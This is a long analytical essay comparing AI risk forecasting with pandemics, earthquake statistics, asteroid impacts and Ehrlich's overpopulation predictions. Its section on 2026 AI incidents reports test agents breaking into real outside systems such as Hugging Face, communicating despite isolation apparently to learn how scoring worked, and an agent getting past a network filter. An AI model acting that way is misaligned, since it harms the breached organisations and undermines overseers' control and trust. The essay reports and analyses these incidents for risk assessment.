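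He also argues that experts are poor judges of how close a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Surveyed AI researchers gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every occupation, but 44 years when asked about every task. Yudkowsky picked Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, and he grants that earlier people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. His examples therefore show that a confident forecast of a long wait is weak evidence, but not that the wait will be short or that AGI will be dangerous.

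In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) disputes his account of alarms. People often ignore real ones, and in one experiment participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang. She agrees that people are less cautious about danger when others are watching, but she doesn't think they need an alarm before they can act.

The events of 2020 give each of them some support. The World Health Organization declared a global emergency around the end of January, which is about as close to an official alarm as a pandemic can have, and by Falkovich's account most people ignored it. People came to agree that the outbreak was real within a few weeks, when the virus was visibly spreading in Italy and the United States, but the delay had already done serious harm. Yudkowsky expects that AGI, unlike the pandemic, would leave no time between general agreement and catastrophe, but the pandemic cannot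 test that claim about AI.

### The "February 2020" essay

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, compared AI directly with COVID-19 (Shumer, 2026). He asked readers to think back to February 2020 and wrote that AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. His main evidence was that, in his own work, he could describe an app to an AI system, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience soon.

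Shumer's advice fits the comparison badly. Sensible people in February 2020 tried to avoid the virus, whereas he told readers to pay for the best AI models, practise with them for an hour a day and get ahead of their colleagues. He also suggested building up savings, which is closer to Falkovich's beans. He was worried about the loss of office jobs, so even a perfect analogy would have provided little information about a global catastrophe.

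Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that COVID-19 spread regardless of human institutions, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. This overstates the contrast, because institutions in South Korea did slow the virus. The objection still works well against Shumer's timetable for AI's effects on jobs, since a law firm can take years to change how it works. It is weaker against warnings about misuse, because criminals don't have to go through a procurement process.

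Chilson and Frazier (2026) argue in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply in the same magazine, that comparing AI to a disease that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict a useful technology. They would prefer tax credits for AI training and laws that protect people's right to use AI. Their objection is a reason to choose words carefully, but a frightening analogy can still be correct, so the growth itself still needs examining.

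### What is growing in AI

The growth figures people usually cite come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, researchers time people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to AI models, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first reported that this length, the model's "time horizon", was doubling about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, it gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The horizon was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5.

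METR attaches several warnings to these numbers. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and in May METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The tasks are also narrower than most jobs. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, the original graph combined three sets of tasks, one of which consisted of software steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds. A 50% success rate is also a low standard, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* points out that a business run by a system with that success rate would not last long.

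Even if the measurements are right, a week's delay matters less than it does in a fast epidemic. At a doubling time of 89 days, time horizons grow about 6% in a week, while cases in an epidemic that doubles every three days grow fivefold. Time horizons take about seven months to grow that much, which is long enough for a hospital to respond but often too short for a legislature. If a law takes two years to pass, time horizons would grow about 300-fold in the meantime at the recent rate, or 11-fold at the rate METR first reported. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long, because growth depends on money, computer chips and new ideas, and can't be calculated from something like the biology of infection.

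The more serious difference is that in an epidemic the growing quantity is itself the harm, or very close to it. An epidemiologist can multiply cases by a fatality rate to estimate deaths. No such rate converts a time horizon, measured in hours of programming, into deaths, and people disagree about whether greater capability leads to catastrophe at all. Suppose one analyst thinks the chance of losing control over AI rises steadily with the time horizon. A second thinks it stays near zero until systems can carry out projects lasting months, then jumps. A third thinks it depends on how developers train their systems and hardly at all on the time horizon. All three would expect the same METR graph, so they cannot use it to determine who is right.

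An AI system that copied itself from machine to machine would be much more like an epidemic. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt identifies new self-replicating organisms as one of the common causes of past disasters, and he notes that AI can also copy itself and adapt quickly. But the two studies of AI self-replication that Uuk and colleagues reviewed had opposing results. If an AI did spread this way, defenders could count the copies and track how many new machines each one reached, as they would with a virus, though the count would not show what each copy was going to do.

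A better argument for starting early on AI doesn't depend on exponential growth. Yudkowsky, borrowing from Stuart Russell, argues that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would begin preparing now because preparation takes time. The 1976 swine flu vaccine also required early preparation, since producers needed roosters to fertilise the eggs in which it was grown. Even thin evidence can justify funding tests for dangerous AI behaviour, which is like making and storing the vaccine, while banning powerful models is closer to vaccinating 45 million people.

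## Earthquakes as an analogy: inferring large events from small ones

A large earthquake arrives within seconds, unlike an epidemic, which grows for weeks before it does most of its harm. Nobody has found a reliable way to predict the week, or even the decade, in which a large earthquake will come. Engineers still design buildings to withstand strong earthquakes because seismologists can estimate roughly how often they happen. People who study other catastrophes draw two lessons from this. Researchers can sometimes estimate an event's long-run rate well enough to be useful even when they can't predict its timing, and they can use common small events to estimate the rate of rare large ones.

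Worldwide figures show the first lesson best. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Lists, Maps, and Statistics*, counts 27 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more from 2000 to 2021, or about 1.2 a year. Four of those years had none, while 2007 had four. Someone who knew only the rate could have planned sensibly for the whole period but could not have predicted the four earthquakes in 2007.

Large earthquakes are harder to forecast on a single fault because it breaks so seldom. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, describe a site on California's San Andreas fault where geologists have dated a long series of large earthquakes. The average interval is 132 years, but the intervals vary so much that estimates made in 1989 of the chance of another before 2019 ranged from 7% to 51%. Seismologists also disagree about whether a quiet fault is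 ever "due". In some models strain builds up after each earthquake, so the chance of another starts low and rises. In others the chance stays constant, so an average interval of 500 years means a 10% chance in the next 50 years, however long ago the last earthquake was.

### The Gutenberg-Richter law

Small earthquakes help because their numbers follow a pattern that the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described in the 1940s:

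log10 N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or greater. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b measures how quickly N falls as M rises. In most places b is close to 1, so each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer.

Suppose a seismologist has the USGS counts for magnitudes 5 and 6 but has never seen a larger earthquake. The Gutenberg-Richter law is log10 N = a − bM, where N is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude M. Each year the world has 1,766 earthquakes of at least magnitude 5 and 152 of at least magnitude 6. The first count is 11.6 times the second, so b is log10(11.6), or 1.065, and a is log10(152) + 1.065 × 6, or 8.57. For magnitude 9, log10 N is then 8.57 − 1.065 × 9 = −1.015, and N is about 0.10 a year.

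| Magnitude at least | Recorded per year | Extrapolated from magnitudes 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,766 | (used for the estimate) |
| 6 | 152 | (used for the estimate) |
| 7 | 15 | 13 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

*Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) counts five magnitude 9 earthquakes in the last hundred years. The crude extrapolation gives ten. Being off by a factor of two is a small error considering that a magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 30,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 6. Kagan and Jackson get a closer estimate, 5.2 a century, by counting only earthquakes in subduction zones, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, though they call the nearly perfect match a coincidence.

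### Heavy tails

An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy, according to *Earthquake Facts and Statistics*. Such earthquakes are only about a tenth as common, so those between magnitudes 8 and 9 together release roughly three times as much energy as those between 7 and 8. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the total harm. Human height does not have a heavy tail, because nobody is three times as tall as the average person, and one more very tall person barely changes a city's average.

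Earthquake deaths have a heavy tail too. The USGS table lists about 809,000 deaths from 2000 to 2019, 65% of them in 2004 and 2010. The median year had about 3,200 deaths, and the average was about 40,000 a year. An estimate based only on 2012 to 2019 would have put the average at about 2,500 a year, roughly a sixteenth of the 20-year figure. With a heavy tail, quiet stretches are to be expected most of the time, so they are weak evidence about the long-run average.

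However, an earthquake's death toll doesn't depend only on its magnitude. Most earthquake deaths in 2010 were in Haiti, where an earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck close to a crowded city of weak buildings. Forecasters can use the Gutenberg-Richter law to estimate how often earthquakes of a given magnitude will occur, but they have to estimate separately how much harm those earthquakes would do.

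### Asteroid impacts

Researchers infer the frequency of large asteroid impacts from small ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes, but they can also use physics to estimate the damage. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physical assumptions to estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and make agriculture collapse worldwide.

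An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts combine. Suppose impacts with the energy of at least one megaton of TNT happen once a century, and each tenfold rise in energy makes them five times rarer. If it takes 100,000 megatons to ruin agriculture, which is five tenfold rises, an impact that large happens about once in 312,500 years (100 × 5^5). If researchers have overestimated the threshold tenfold, the answer becomes once in 62,500 years. That error is serious but limited, and better physics can reduce it.

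There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters have assumed that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, which at least gives them a threshold. But the essay points out that this assumption is much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and that it doesn't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

### Parkfield, Haicheng and Tohoku

Between 1857 and 1966, six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault, at intervals of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, expected the next one before 1993, and the USGS adopted the prediction with 95% confidence. Scientists installed instruments throughout the area, but the earthquake did not come until 2004. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction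 and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious precursors and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

The 2004 earthquake changed the estimated long-run rate only slightly, raising the average interval from 22 years to 24.5. The mistake was to assume that the next interval would be close to the average. Past intervals had ranged from 12 to 32 years, so nobody should have been 95% sure that the next would be shorter than 27. A successful prediction wouldn't have proved much either, because even if earthquakes came at random at the same average rate, there would have been a chance of about 30% of one between the prediction and the deadline. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* also objects that the prediction was vague enough for a chance event to fit it.

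On 4 February 1975, ten years before the Parkfield experiment, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Haicheng, in north-east China. Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* reports that small earthquakes had shaken the area for months, and that one of magnitude 5.1 that morning led some local officials to order evacuations and many other people to leave home on their own. The government later announced that its scientists had predicted the earthquake and saved many thousands of lives, and a USGS page calls the prediction "an extraordinary achievement". But in 2006 an international group of scientists who had seen the records reported that there had been no official short-term prediction. They concluded that the foreshocks alone prompted the final decisions to evacuate, according to a summary of their report in *This Day in History*, in the magazine That's.

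To find out whether swarms of small earthquakes are a useful warning, someone would have to count the swarms that no large earthquake followed and the large earthquakes that had no swarm. China had an example of each. A few weeks before the Haicheng earthquake, officials predicted one of magnitude 5 that never came, and 600 oil workers stayed away from work. In July 1976 an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck Tangshan with no foreshocks and killed about 242,000 people by the official count. Seismologists can use small earthquakes to estimate how many large ones to expect over many years, but not to tell which small one will come just before a large one.

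The forecast for Tohoku, on Japan's north-east coast, got the size wrong, which is a more serious problem for extrapolation than the failures to give a date at Parkfield and Haicheng. Official forecasters had put a 99% probability on a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off part of that coast within 30 years. They had divided the undersea trench into segments and assumed that these would not break together. On 11 March 2011 five segments broke at once, in a magnitude 9 earthquake that released about 150 times as much energy as the one forecast. The tsunami went over sea walls 10 metres high, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

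Stein and colleagues trace the error to a short record. A 1980 study had found magnitude 9 earthquakes only where a young plate was sinking quickly. This pattern made physical sense and seemed to rule out such an earthquake at Tohoku. But fewer than one occurs per decade worldwide, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950, so most subduction zones had not had time to produce one in that period. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake reached magnitude 9.3 where the theory implied a maximum of about 8, and with newer data the pattern disappeared. Geologists also had evidence of a huge tsunami near Tohoku in the year 869, and some villages had stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain height, but the mapmakers had not yet fully taken this evidence into account.

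Stein and colleagues also describe a simulation that shows how a short record can lead to wrong conclusions. It produced 10,000 artificial earthquake histories, each half as long as the average interval between large earthquakes. Of these, 46% contained no large earthquake, so a seismologist would conclude that the fault only produces smaller ones. Almost all the others contained exactly one, which would make large earthquakes seem twice as frequent as they were. No history of that length could give the right rate, because that would require half a large earthquake, and the count must be a whole number.

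A better method, available before 2011, starts from the measured speed of the plates. Earthquakes have to account for much of that movement, and Kagan and Jackson argue that small and moderate ones are not enough, so there must be some very large ones. Studies using this kind of reasoning had already put the upper limit for subduction zones between magnitude 8.5 and 9.6, compared with about 7.7 on the official map for Tohoku. Kagan and Jackson estimate that a magnitude 9 earthquake happens there every 300 to 400 years. This is hard to reconcile with the record, which may contain no earthquake that large between 869 and 2011. If the average interval is 382 years, a gap that long has only a 5% chance of occurring. Kagan and Jackson reply that an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large. Other researchers prefer intervals of 500 to 1,000 years.

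The Gutenberg-Richter law therefore held up better at Tohoku than the judgments about where to cut it off. Stein and colleagues admit that judging maps by the earthquakes that happened is biased, because it leaves out places where a map correctly showed low danger. Even when a forecast of 0.1% is sound, the event will occasionally happen. But the earthquakes in China's Sichuan province in 2008 and in Haiti in 2010 also struck areas that maps had marked as fairly safe, and in both cases the mapmakers had relied too much on recent activity.

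### When extrapolation is justified

Extrapolating from small events to a catastrophe is reasonable under three conditions:

1. The same mechanism produces events of every size.
2. The record of small events is complete, or misses a known share of them.
3. Nothing between the largest recorded event and the catastrophe cuts the series off or changes its slope.

Earthquakes satisfy the first condition fairly well. Kagan and Jackson found that a single relation between rupture length and magnitude holds for earthquakes up to the largest on record. Seismologists can also say how complete their records are. One catalogue that Kagan and Jackson used includes every earthquake above magnitude 6.5 from 1900 on and every one above 5.5 from 1964 on.

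Undercounting small events can badly distort estimates of how often large ones happen. Suppose a hazard causes 1,000 small accidents a year, 100 medium ones, 10 large ones and one catastrophe. An analyst hears about every medium accident but only 200 of the small ones, and has no data on large accidents or catastrophes. She concludes that each step up in severity halves the number of accidents, so she expects 50 large accidents and 25 catastrophes a year, which is 25 times the true number of catastrophes.

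The third condition is the hardest to check because the evidence is missing where it matters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* applies the method to human history. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about 0.02 a year, and killing ten times as large a share seems to be about ten times rarer. Extending that trend to 100% would predict human extinction once every 5,000 years. The fossil record suggests that a species lasts about a million years on average, so this estimate would be 200 times the natural rate. Events must therefore become rarer than the trend predicts as the share killed approaches 100%. Epidemics, for example, tend to slow down when a disease has killed most of the people it could spread to. The trend also fails for smaller events. Those that kill 0.1% of humanity are less than half as common as it predicts, though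 historians may have failed to record some of them.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had taken part and had communicated with one another, although the test was supposed to keep them apart. It concluded that they seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and later disclosed a fourth incident. If such incidents are related to AI catastrophes as small earthquakes are to large ones, their frequency might indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

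There is a good case for treating these incidents as part of a series. In the Hugging Face incident, agents went beyond the limits of a test and used a real system that seemed to help with their assigned task. More capable agents with a larger task might do the same to a bank, a power grid or their developer's security, and might be much harder to stop. Incidents at two companies within a few months are also hard to dismiss as a freak accident. The fact that nothing worse has happened is not very reassuring, because capable agents have been in use for only a few years. The Tohoku earthquake showed how easily people mistake the largest event in a short record for the largest event possible.

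The first argument against the analogy is that small incidents may have different causes from large ones. People regained control in all these incidents, so none of them was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. An agent that breaks into a server to improve its score may have no tendency to resist being switched off. And where a badly configured test let a model reach a real target, part of the cause was an ordinary human mistake. Such mistakes might cause many small incidents without ever causing a large one.

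The record is also incomplete. Outsiders know only about incidents that developers noticed and chose to disclose, and Anthropic did not announce some incidents from April until the end of July. A developer that has just had one incident will search its logs for others, so the number of known incidents can rise even if agents behave no worse than before.

There is no agreed magnitude scale for AI incidents, and without one nobody can estimate the slope, meaning how quickly incidents become rarer as harm increases. Suppose an analyst counts ten incidents a year and thinks a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm, which is six tenfold steps. If incidents become ten times rarer with each step, she should expect one catastrophe every 100,000 years, but if they become only three times rarer, she should expect one every 73 years. She can't tell which is closer from a handful of incidents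 of about the same size.

Even a perfect record of incidents would soon be out of date. A fault behaves much the same for thousands of years, but developers replace their models every few months and change their safeguards after an incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work and introduced stricter controls. Better safeguards should make incidents rarer, while more capable models could make them more frequent or more harmful, and a simple count can't separate the two effects. In September, after the first round of changes, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter. The new controls evidently hadn't stopped such incidents, but one case doesn't show whether incidents had become less common.

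A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* made a related point in a comment. Asteroids hit the Earth whatever people do, so researchers can estimate the natural rate first and then how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no natural rate, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of building a product anyone would want to buy.

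The incidents are good evidence that agents can reach real outside systems and that the barriers around some tests in 2026 were too weak. But the incidents don't meet any of the three conditions well enough to give a rate for catastrophes, and any rate calculated from them would depend mostly on the slope the analyst assumed.

### Preparing without a date

Builders can prepare for earthquakes without predictions like the one that failed at Parkfield. Hazard maps typically show how much shaking is likely over 50 years, and Wyss (2012) explains that they help set how much shaking a building should withstand. Since most buildings last 50 to 100 years, a long-run rate is the right kind of information for a building code. Knowing the date of an earthquake would be of limited use anyway, because people could leave a weak building beforehand, but the building would still be exposed to the shaking.

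Suppose a strong earthquake hits a town once every 500 years on average, which gives a 9.5% chance in 50 years. If strengthening a house costs $20,000 and would prevent $300,000 of damage, the expected saving over those 50 years is about $28,600, so the work is worthwhile. If the true rate is once in 2,000 years, the expected saving falls to about $7,400, and the owner would need another reason to do the work, such as protecting the people inside. She can make this decision without knowing when the earthquake will come, as long as her estimate of the rate is roughly right.

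Preparing for an event of the wrong size can make people less safe. Kamaishi, a city on the Tohoku coast, had a $1.6 billion breakwater that collapsed in the 2011 tsunami, and 935 people in the city died. According to Stein and colleagues, many of them had time to escape after the warnings but stayed because they believed they were protected. The planned replacements along the coast are about 12 metres high, enough for the tsunamis engineers expect every 200 to 300 years. For anything larger, the authorities intend to rely on evacuation and on rules about where people may build.

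Some precautions don't require predicting when an earthquake will happen or having much confidence in how often earthquakes occur. Japan's warning system detects an earthquake once it has started and sends an alert before the worst shaking arrives. Science Friday reports that in 2011 the system gave about 90 seconds' notice, enough for high-speed trains to slow down and for students to get under their desks.

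Monitoring AI agents and being able to shut them down quickly would serve a similar purpose, if the agents don't interfere. Developers can use past break-ins to justify isolating their test networks better, much as a town can use frequent small fires to justify buying a fire engine. Supporters of a long halt to training advanced models can't justify it by the rate of small incidents unless they also explain how one of those incidents would grow into a catastrophe.

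## Overpopulation as an analogy: what failed predictions show

Official forecasters underestimated the danger at Tohoku, but in the 1960s several scientists overestimated the danger of population growth. They extended a well-measured trend and predicted famines far worse than any that followed. The best known of them was Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies. Commentators now often cite his failed predictions as a reason to ignore warnings about AI.

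### What Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, declared that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He wrote the book with his wife Anne, and its argument has five steps:

1. A population grows for as long as births outnumber deaths.
2. Medicine had cut deaths in poor countries while births stayed high. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate halved in less than ten years after people began using DDT against malarial mosquitoes.
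3. World population was therefore growing by about 2% a year, a rate that doubles it every 35 years.
4. Food production in poor countries had kept up until about 1958 and then begun to fall behind. In 1966 there was 2% less food for each person on Earth.
5. More than 40% of people in those countries were under 15 and would soon have children of their own.

Ehrlich argued that either birth rates would fall or death rates would rise, and he saw no sign of birth rates falling in most poor countries. He expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve each year in the 1970s, and far more later. He knew about the new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice but thought they could gain the world a decade or two at best.

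Ehrlich's predicted dates changed even in the early versions. In a 1967 article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), he expected vast famines between 1970 and 1985. In the first edition of the book, he predicted hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s, and in the 1971 revision he extended that period to include the 1980s.

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a more exact forecast, which named the day. The forecasters had noticed that each doubling of the population took less time than the one before, and they fitted a curve that reached infinity on that date. The actual population that day was about 8.3 billion.

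### What happened instead

Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) is a hostile obituary in a libertarian magazine, but it gives useful figures.

| Measure | Around 1968 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | 12 | 8 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 57 years | 73 years |
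| Undernourished share of people in developing countries | 37% | 8.2% |

The death rate is the clearest test, because Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent it from rising substantially. Deaths from hunger are harder to count because, as he pointed out, hungry people usually die of a disease they would otherwise have survived. He also cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people a year were already starving, so the lowest toll he predicted for the 1970s would not have been an increase. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, puts deaths from hunger and malnutrition at about 212,000 in 2019, but the figure would be much higher if it included every child who died after being weakened by hunger.

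The Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* goes too far in claiming that there have been no mass famines since 1970. Its own list of deadly hunger crises includes Ethiopia, North Korea, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, who ruled in the late 1970s. Its claim that governments were to blame for these crises is more defensible.

Since the 1960s, food supply per person has grown by more than a third and the population has grown 2.4-fold, so total supply has roughly tripled. If the population had kept doubling every 35 years, it would now be about 11 billion, or 3.2 times its size in 1968. Today's food supply would have been just enough to give that many people the diet of 1968. By this rough estimate, better seed, fertiliser and irrigation kept diets from getting worse, and falling birth rates allowed them to improve.

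Birth rates fell because people moved to cities, stayed in school longer and gained access to contraception. Trade and food aid helped in the worst years. In 1966 the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop, nine million tons, to India. Ehrlich expected exporters to run short once many countries needed help at once, but India's harvests grew and it needed less aid.

When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the *New York Times* called his predictions "premature". *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), an opinion column in the *Los Angeles Times*, asks which predictions that word could describe. The question is fair because anyone can go on calling a forecast premature indefinitely. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the original book's basic message had become even more important in the forty years since it appeared. Ehrlich deserves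 some credit for giving dates and quantities, which made his predictions easier to prove wrong.

### The wager of 1980

The economist Julian Simon thought that people would find ways round any shortage, because scarcity raises a material's price and the higher price gives them a reason to look for more of it, use less of it or find a substitute. In 1980 Ehrlich picked five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bet Simon that $1,000 worth of them would cost more, after inflation, in ten years' time. The loser would pay the difference. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals' price after inflation had fallen by about 58%.

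The choice of decade may have decided the bet. *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) calls Ehrlich wicked but notes that commodity prices were at a peak in 1980, after a decade in which almost every mineral had become much more expensive. If the two men had bet in 1970, Ehrlich would have done much better.

The result is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Metal prices tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, so five metals over one decade are closer to one observation than to five. If prices had a 60% chance of falling in a given decade under Simon's theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's, someone who thought the theories equally likely before the bet should have given Simon's a 60% probability afterwards. Metal prices also reveal very little about whether people will starve, so harvests and death rates are much better evidence against Ehrlich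 than the bet is.

### The argument from past false alarms

Many people draw a general lesson from Ehrlich's failure. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Confident experts predicted a catastrophe from overpopulation.
2. They were wrong.
3. Today's warnings about AI resemble theirs.
4. Today's warnings are therefore probably wrong.

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who urged early work on AI safety in an essay on fire alarms. It pairs Ehrlich's 1970 statement that "the end will come" within 15 years with Yudkowsky's claim that a superhumanly intelligent AI would most likely kill everyone. It calls both men fatalists who will never admit a mistake, and asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would concede that he was wrong, which is a reasonable question for any forecaster.

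The essay's best argument does not depend on Ehrlich's failed famine predictions, and neither does a reader's objection to it. Yudkowsky had compared people fighting a superior AI to a child playing a chess program. The essay replies that chess has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times, while the real world offers neither advantage. The reader answered that this explains why computers mastered chess first, but doesn't show that harder tasks are beyond them.

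In his CSIS commentary, James Lewis lists COVID-19, peak oil, the energy crisis and a magazine's 1964 announcement that an age of famine had begun as failed predictions. He exempts nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology that could cause an existential catastrophe. He takes global nuclear war seriously because he knows what the weapons do, not because of the record of predictions, since it hasn't happened either. He would have to examine AI in the same way before dismissing it.

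Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The editorial places his words alongside Ehrlich's and a 2018 statement by the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people gave up fossil fuels within five years. Thunberg's statement sets a deadline for giving up fossil fuels but not for extinction, so although it may be badly exaggerated, it has not yet failed.

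Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, also groups AI forecasts with *The Population Bomb* and with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a computer simulation to predict collapse. He argues that in all of them, charts and exponential curves lend false objectivity to a fear. But he distinguishes AI forecasts as "design documents", because they describe what companies with enormous budgets are trying to build. Plant breeders in the 1960s were working to prevent what Ehrlich forecast, whereas AI developers are trying to produce at least the capabilities that AI forecasts predict.

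### The reply to it

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the best-known reply, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*, in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to an online argument that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander answers that people have also given warnings that came true, and have ignored dangers they should have feared, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. One false alarm refutes only the claim that warnings are always right, which nobody makes. He adds that even the coffee example fails, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

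A longer list of false alarms isn't better evidence if somebody chose the items for being false. Suppose historians could find 200 serious warnings of mass death. A critic could name ten false ones whether 180 of the warnings were false or only 40, so his list should not change anyone's estimate of how often such warnings are false.

Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Experts can be wrong about what is impossible, as Rutherford was, but they have also been right, as with perpetual motion.

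Alexander's examples of accurate prophecies (the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS) can be disputed. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that a sceptic would reject all three because nobody predicted them long in advance. Another reader proposed a better rule than the one about coffee, which is that most threats don't materialise when the people describing them stand to gain from being believed. This rule at least gives a reason why the warnings would be false. It applies to a company that advertises how powerful its products are, but much less to Hinton, who had left Google to speak out.

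Using the record fairly would require collecting warnings without knowing how they turned out. A researcher might take every article in certain journals from 1900 to 2000 that warned of more than a million deaths, and write down the mechanism, probability and deadline given in each. She would then find out what happened and what people had done in response. She would also need a list of disasters that killed a million people without any warning, to judge how reassuring it is when experts are silent. Even that sample would contain no accurate warnings of extinction, since nobody would survive to collect them. Alexander places such a survey somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

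### Three ways a warning can fail

A researcher who made such a survey would still have to decide what counts as a false alarm. A failed prediction shows that there was nothing to fear only if the predicted mechanism was never real. The catastrophe may also have failed to happen because people adapted for reasons unrelated to the warning, or because they heard the warning and removed the danger.

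Warnings about the ozone layer led people to remove the danger. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would rise into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer has since begun to recover. Scientists could check every step by measurement, so there is little doubt that the mechanism was real and the agreement worked. Yet according to a reader of Astral Codex Ten, people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer as a case where experts were wrong.

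The year 2000 computer problem is a less clear case. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. A software engineer who commented on Noahpinion remembers discussing the problem in the 1980s, spending the late 1990s on repairs and waiting by the telephone on 1 January 2000, but nobody called. He believes that hundreds of thousands of repairs averted a disaster while the public laughed at the panic.

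If the engineer is right, organisations that made no repairs should have suffered. One of Alexander's readers expected this to happen, because he understood that about half of small businesses, representing a quarter of the economy, had done nothing. They came through almost unharmed, and he still doesn't know why. Another reader suggested that small firms mostly used standard software, which the manufacturers had already repaired. That would fit the engineer's account, but it is also possible that most of the errors would only have been a nuisance. These personal recollections can't settle how much of the fear was justified, but they do count against the people who insisted in late 1999 that nobody could fix the problem in time.

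The famine predictions failed mainly because people adapted. Ehrlich's arithmetic was sound, since a population that doubles every 35 years on a fixed harvest will starve. But he wrongly assumed that people would not change harvests and birth rates in response to hunger, rising prices and new opportunities. Smith argues that researchers such as the agronomist Norman Borlaug, who bred the high-yield wheat, had seen the problem and set out to solve it without Ehrlich's prompting. Farmers were already planting the new varieties when Ehrlich's book appeared, which supports Smith's argument. Earlier warnings may have deserved some of the credit, though, and Iran's religious leaders later introduced a voluntary and very effective family planning programme partly because they were worried about food.

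Luck may also have played a part. Two of Smith's readers conclude from Charles Mann's history of the period, *The Wizard and the Prophet*, that Borlaug could easily have failed, given the complicated genetics of wheat, or could have succeeded only ten years later. If so, Ehrlich was wrong to treat widespread famine as certain but less wrong about the danger. Suppose that in 1968 the chance of the new crops arriving in time was 80%. A careful forecaster would then have given widespread famine a probability of up to 20%, and its absence in the following decades would not have proved her wrong.

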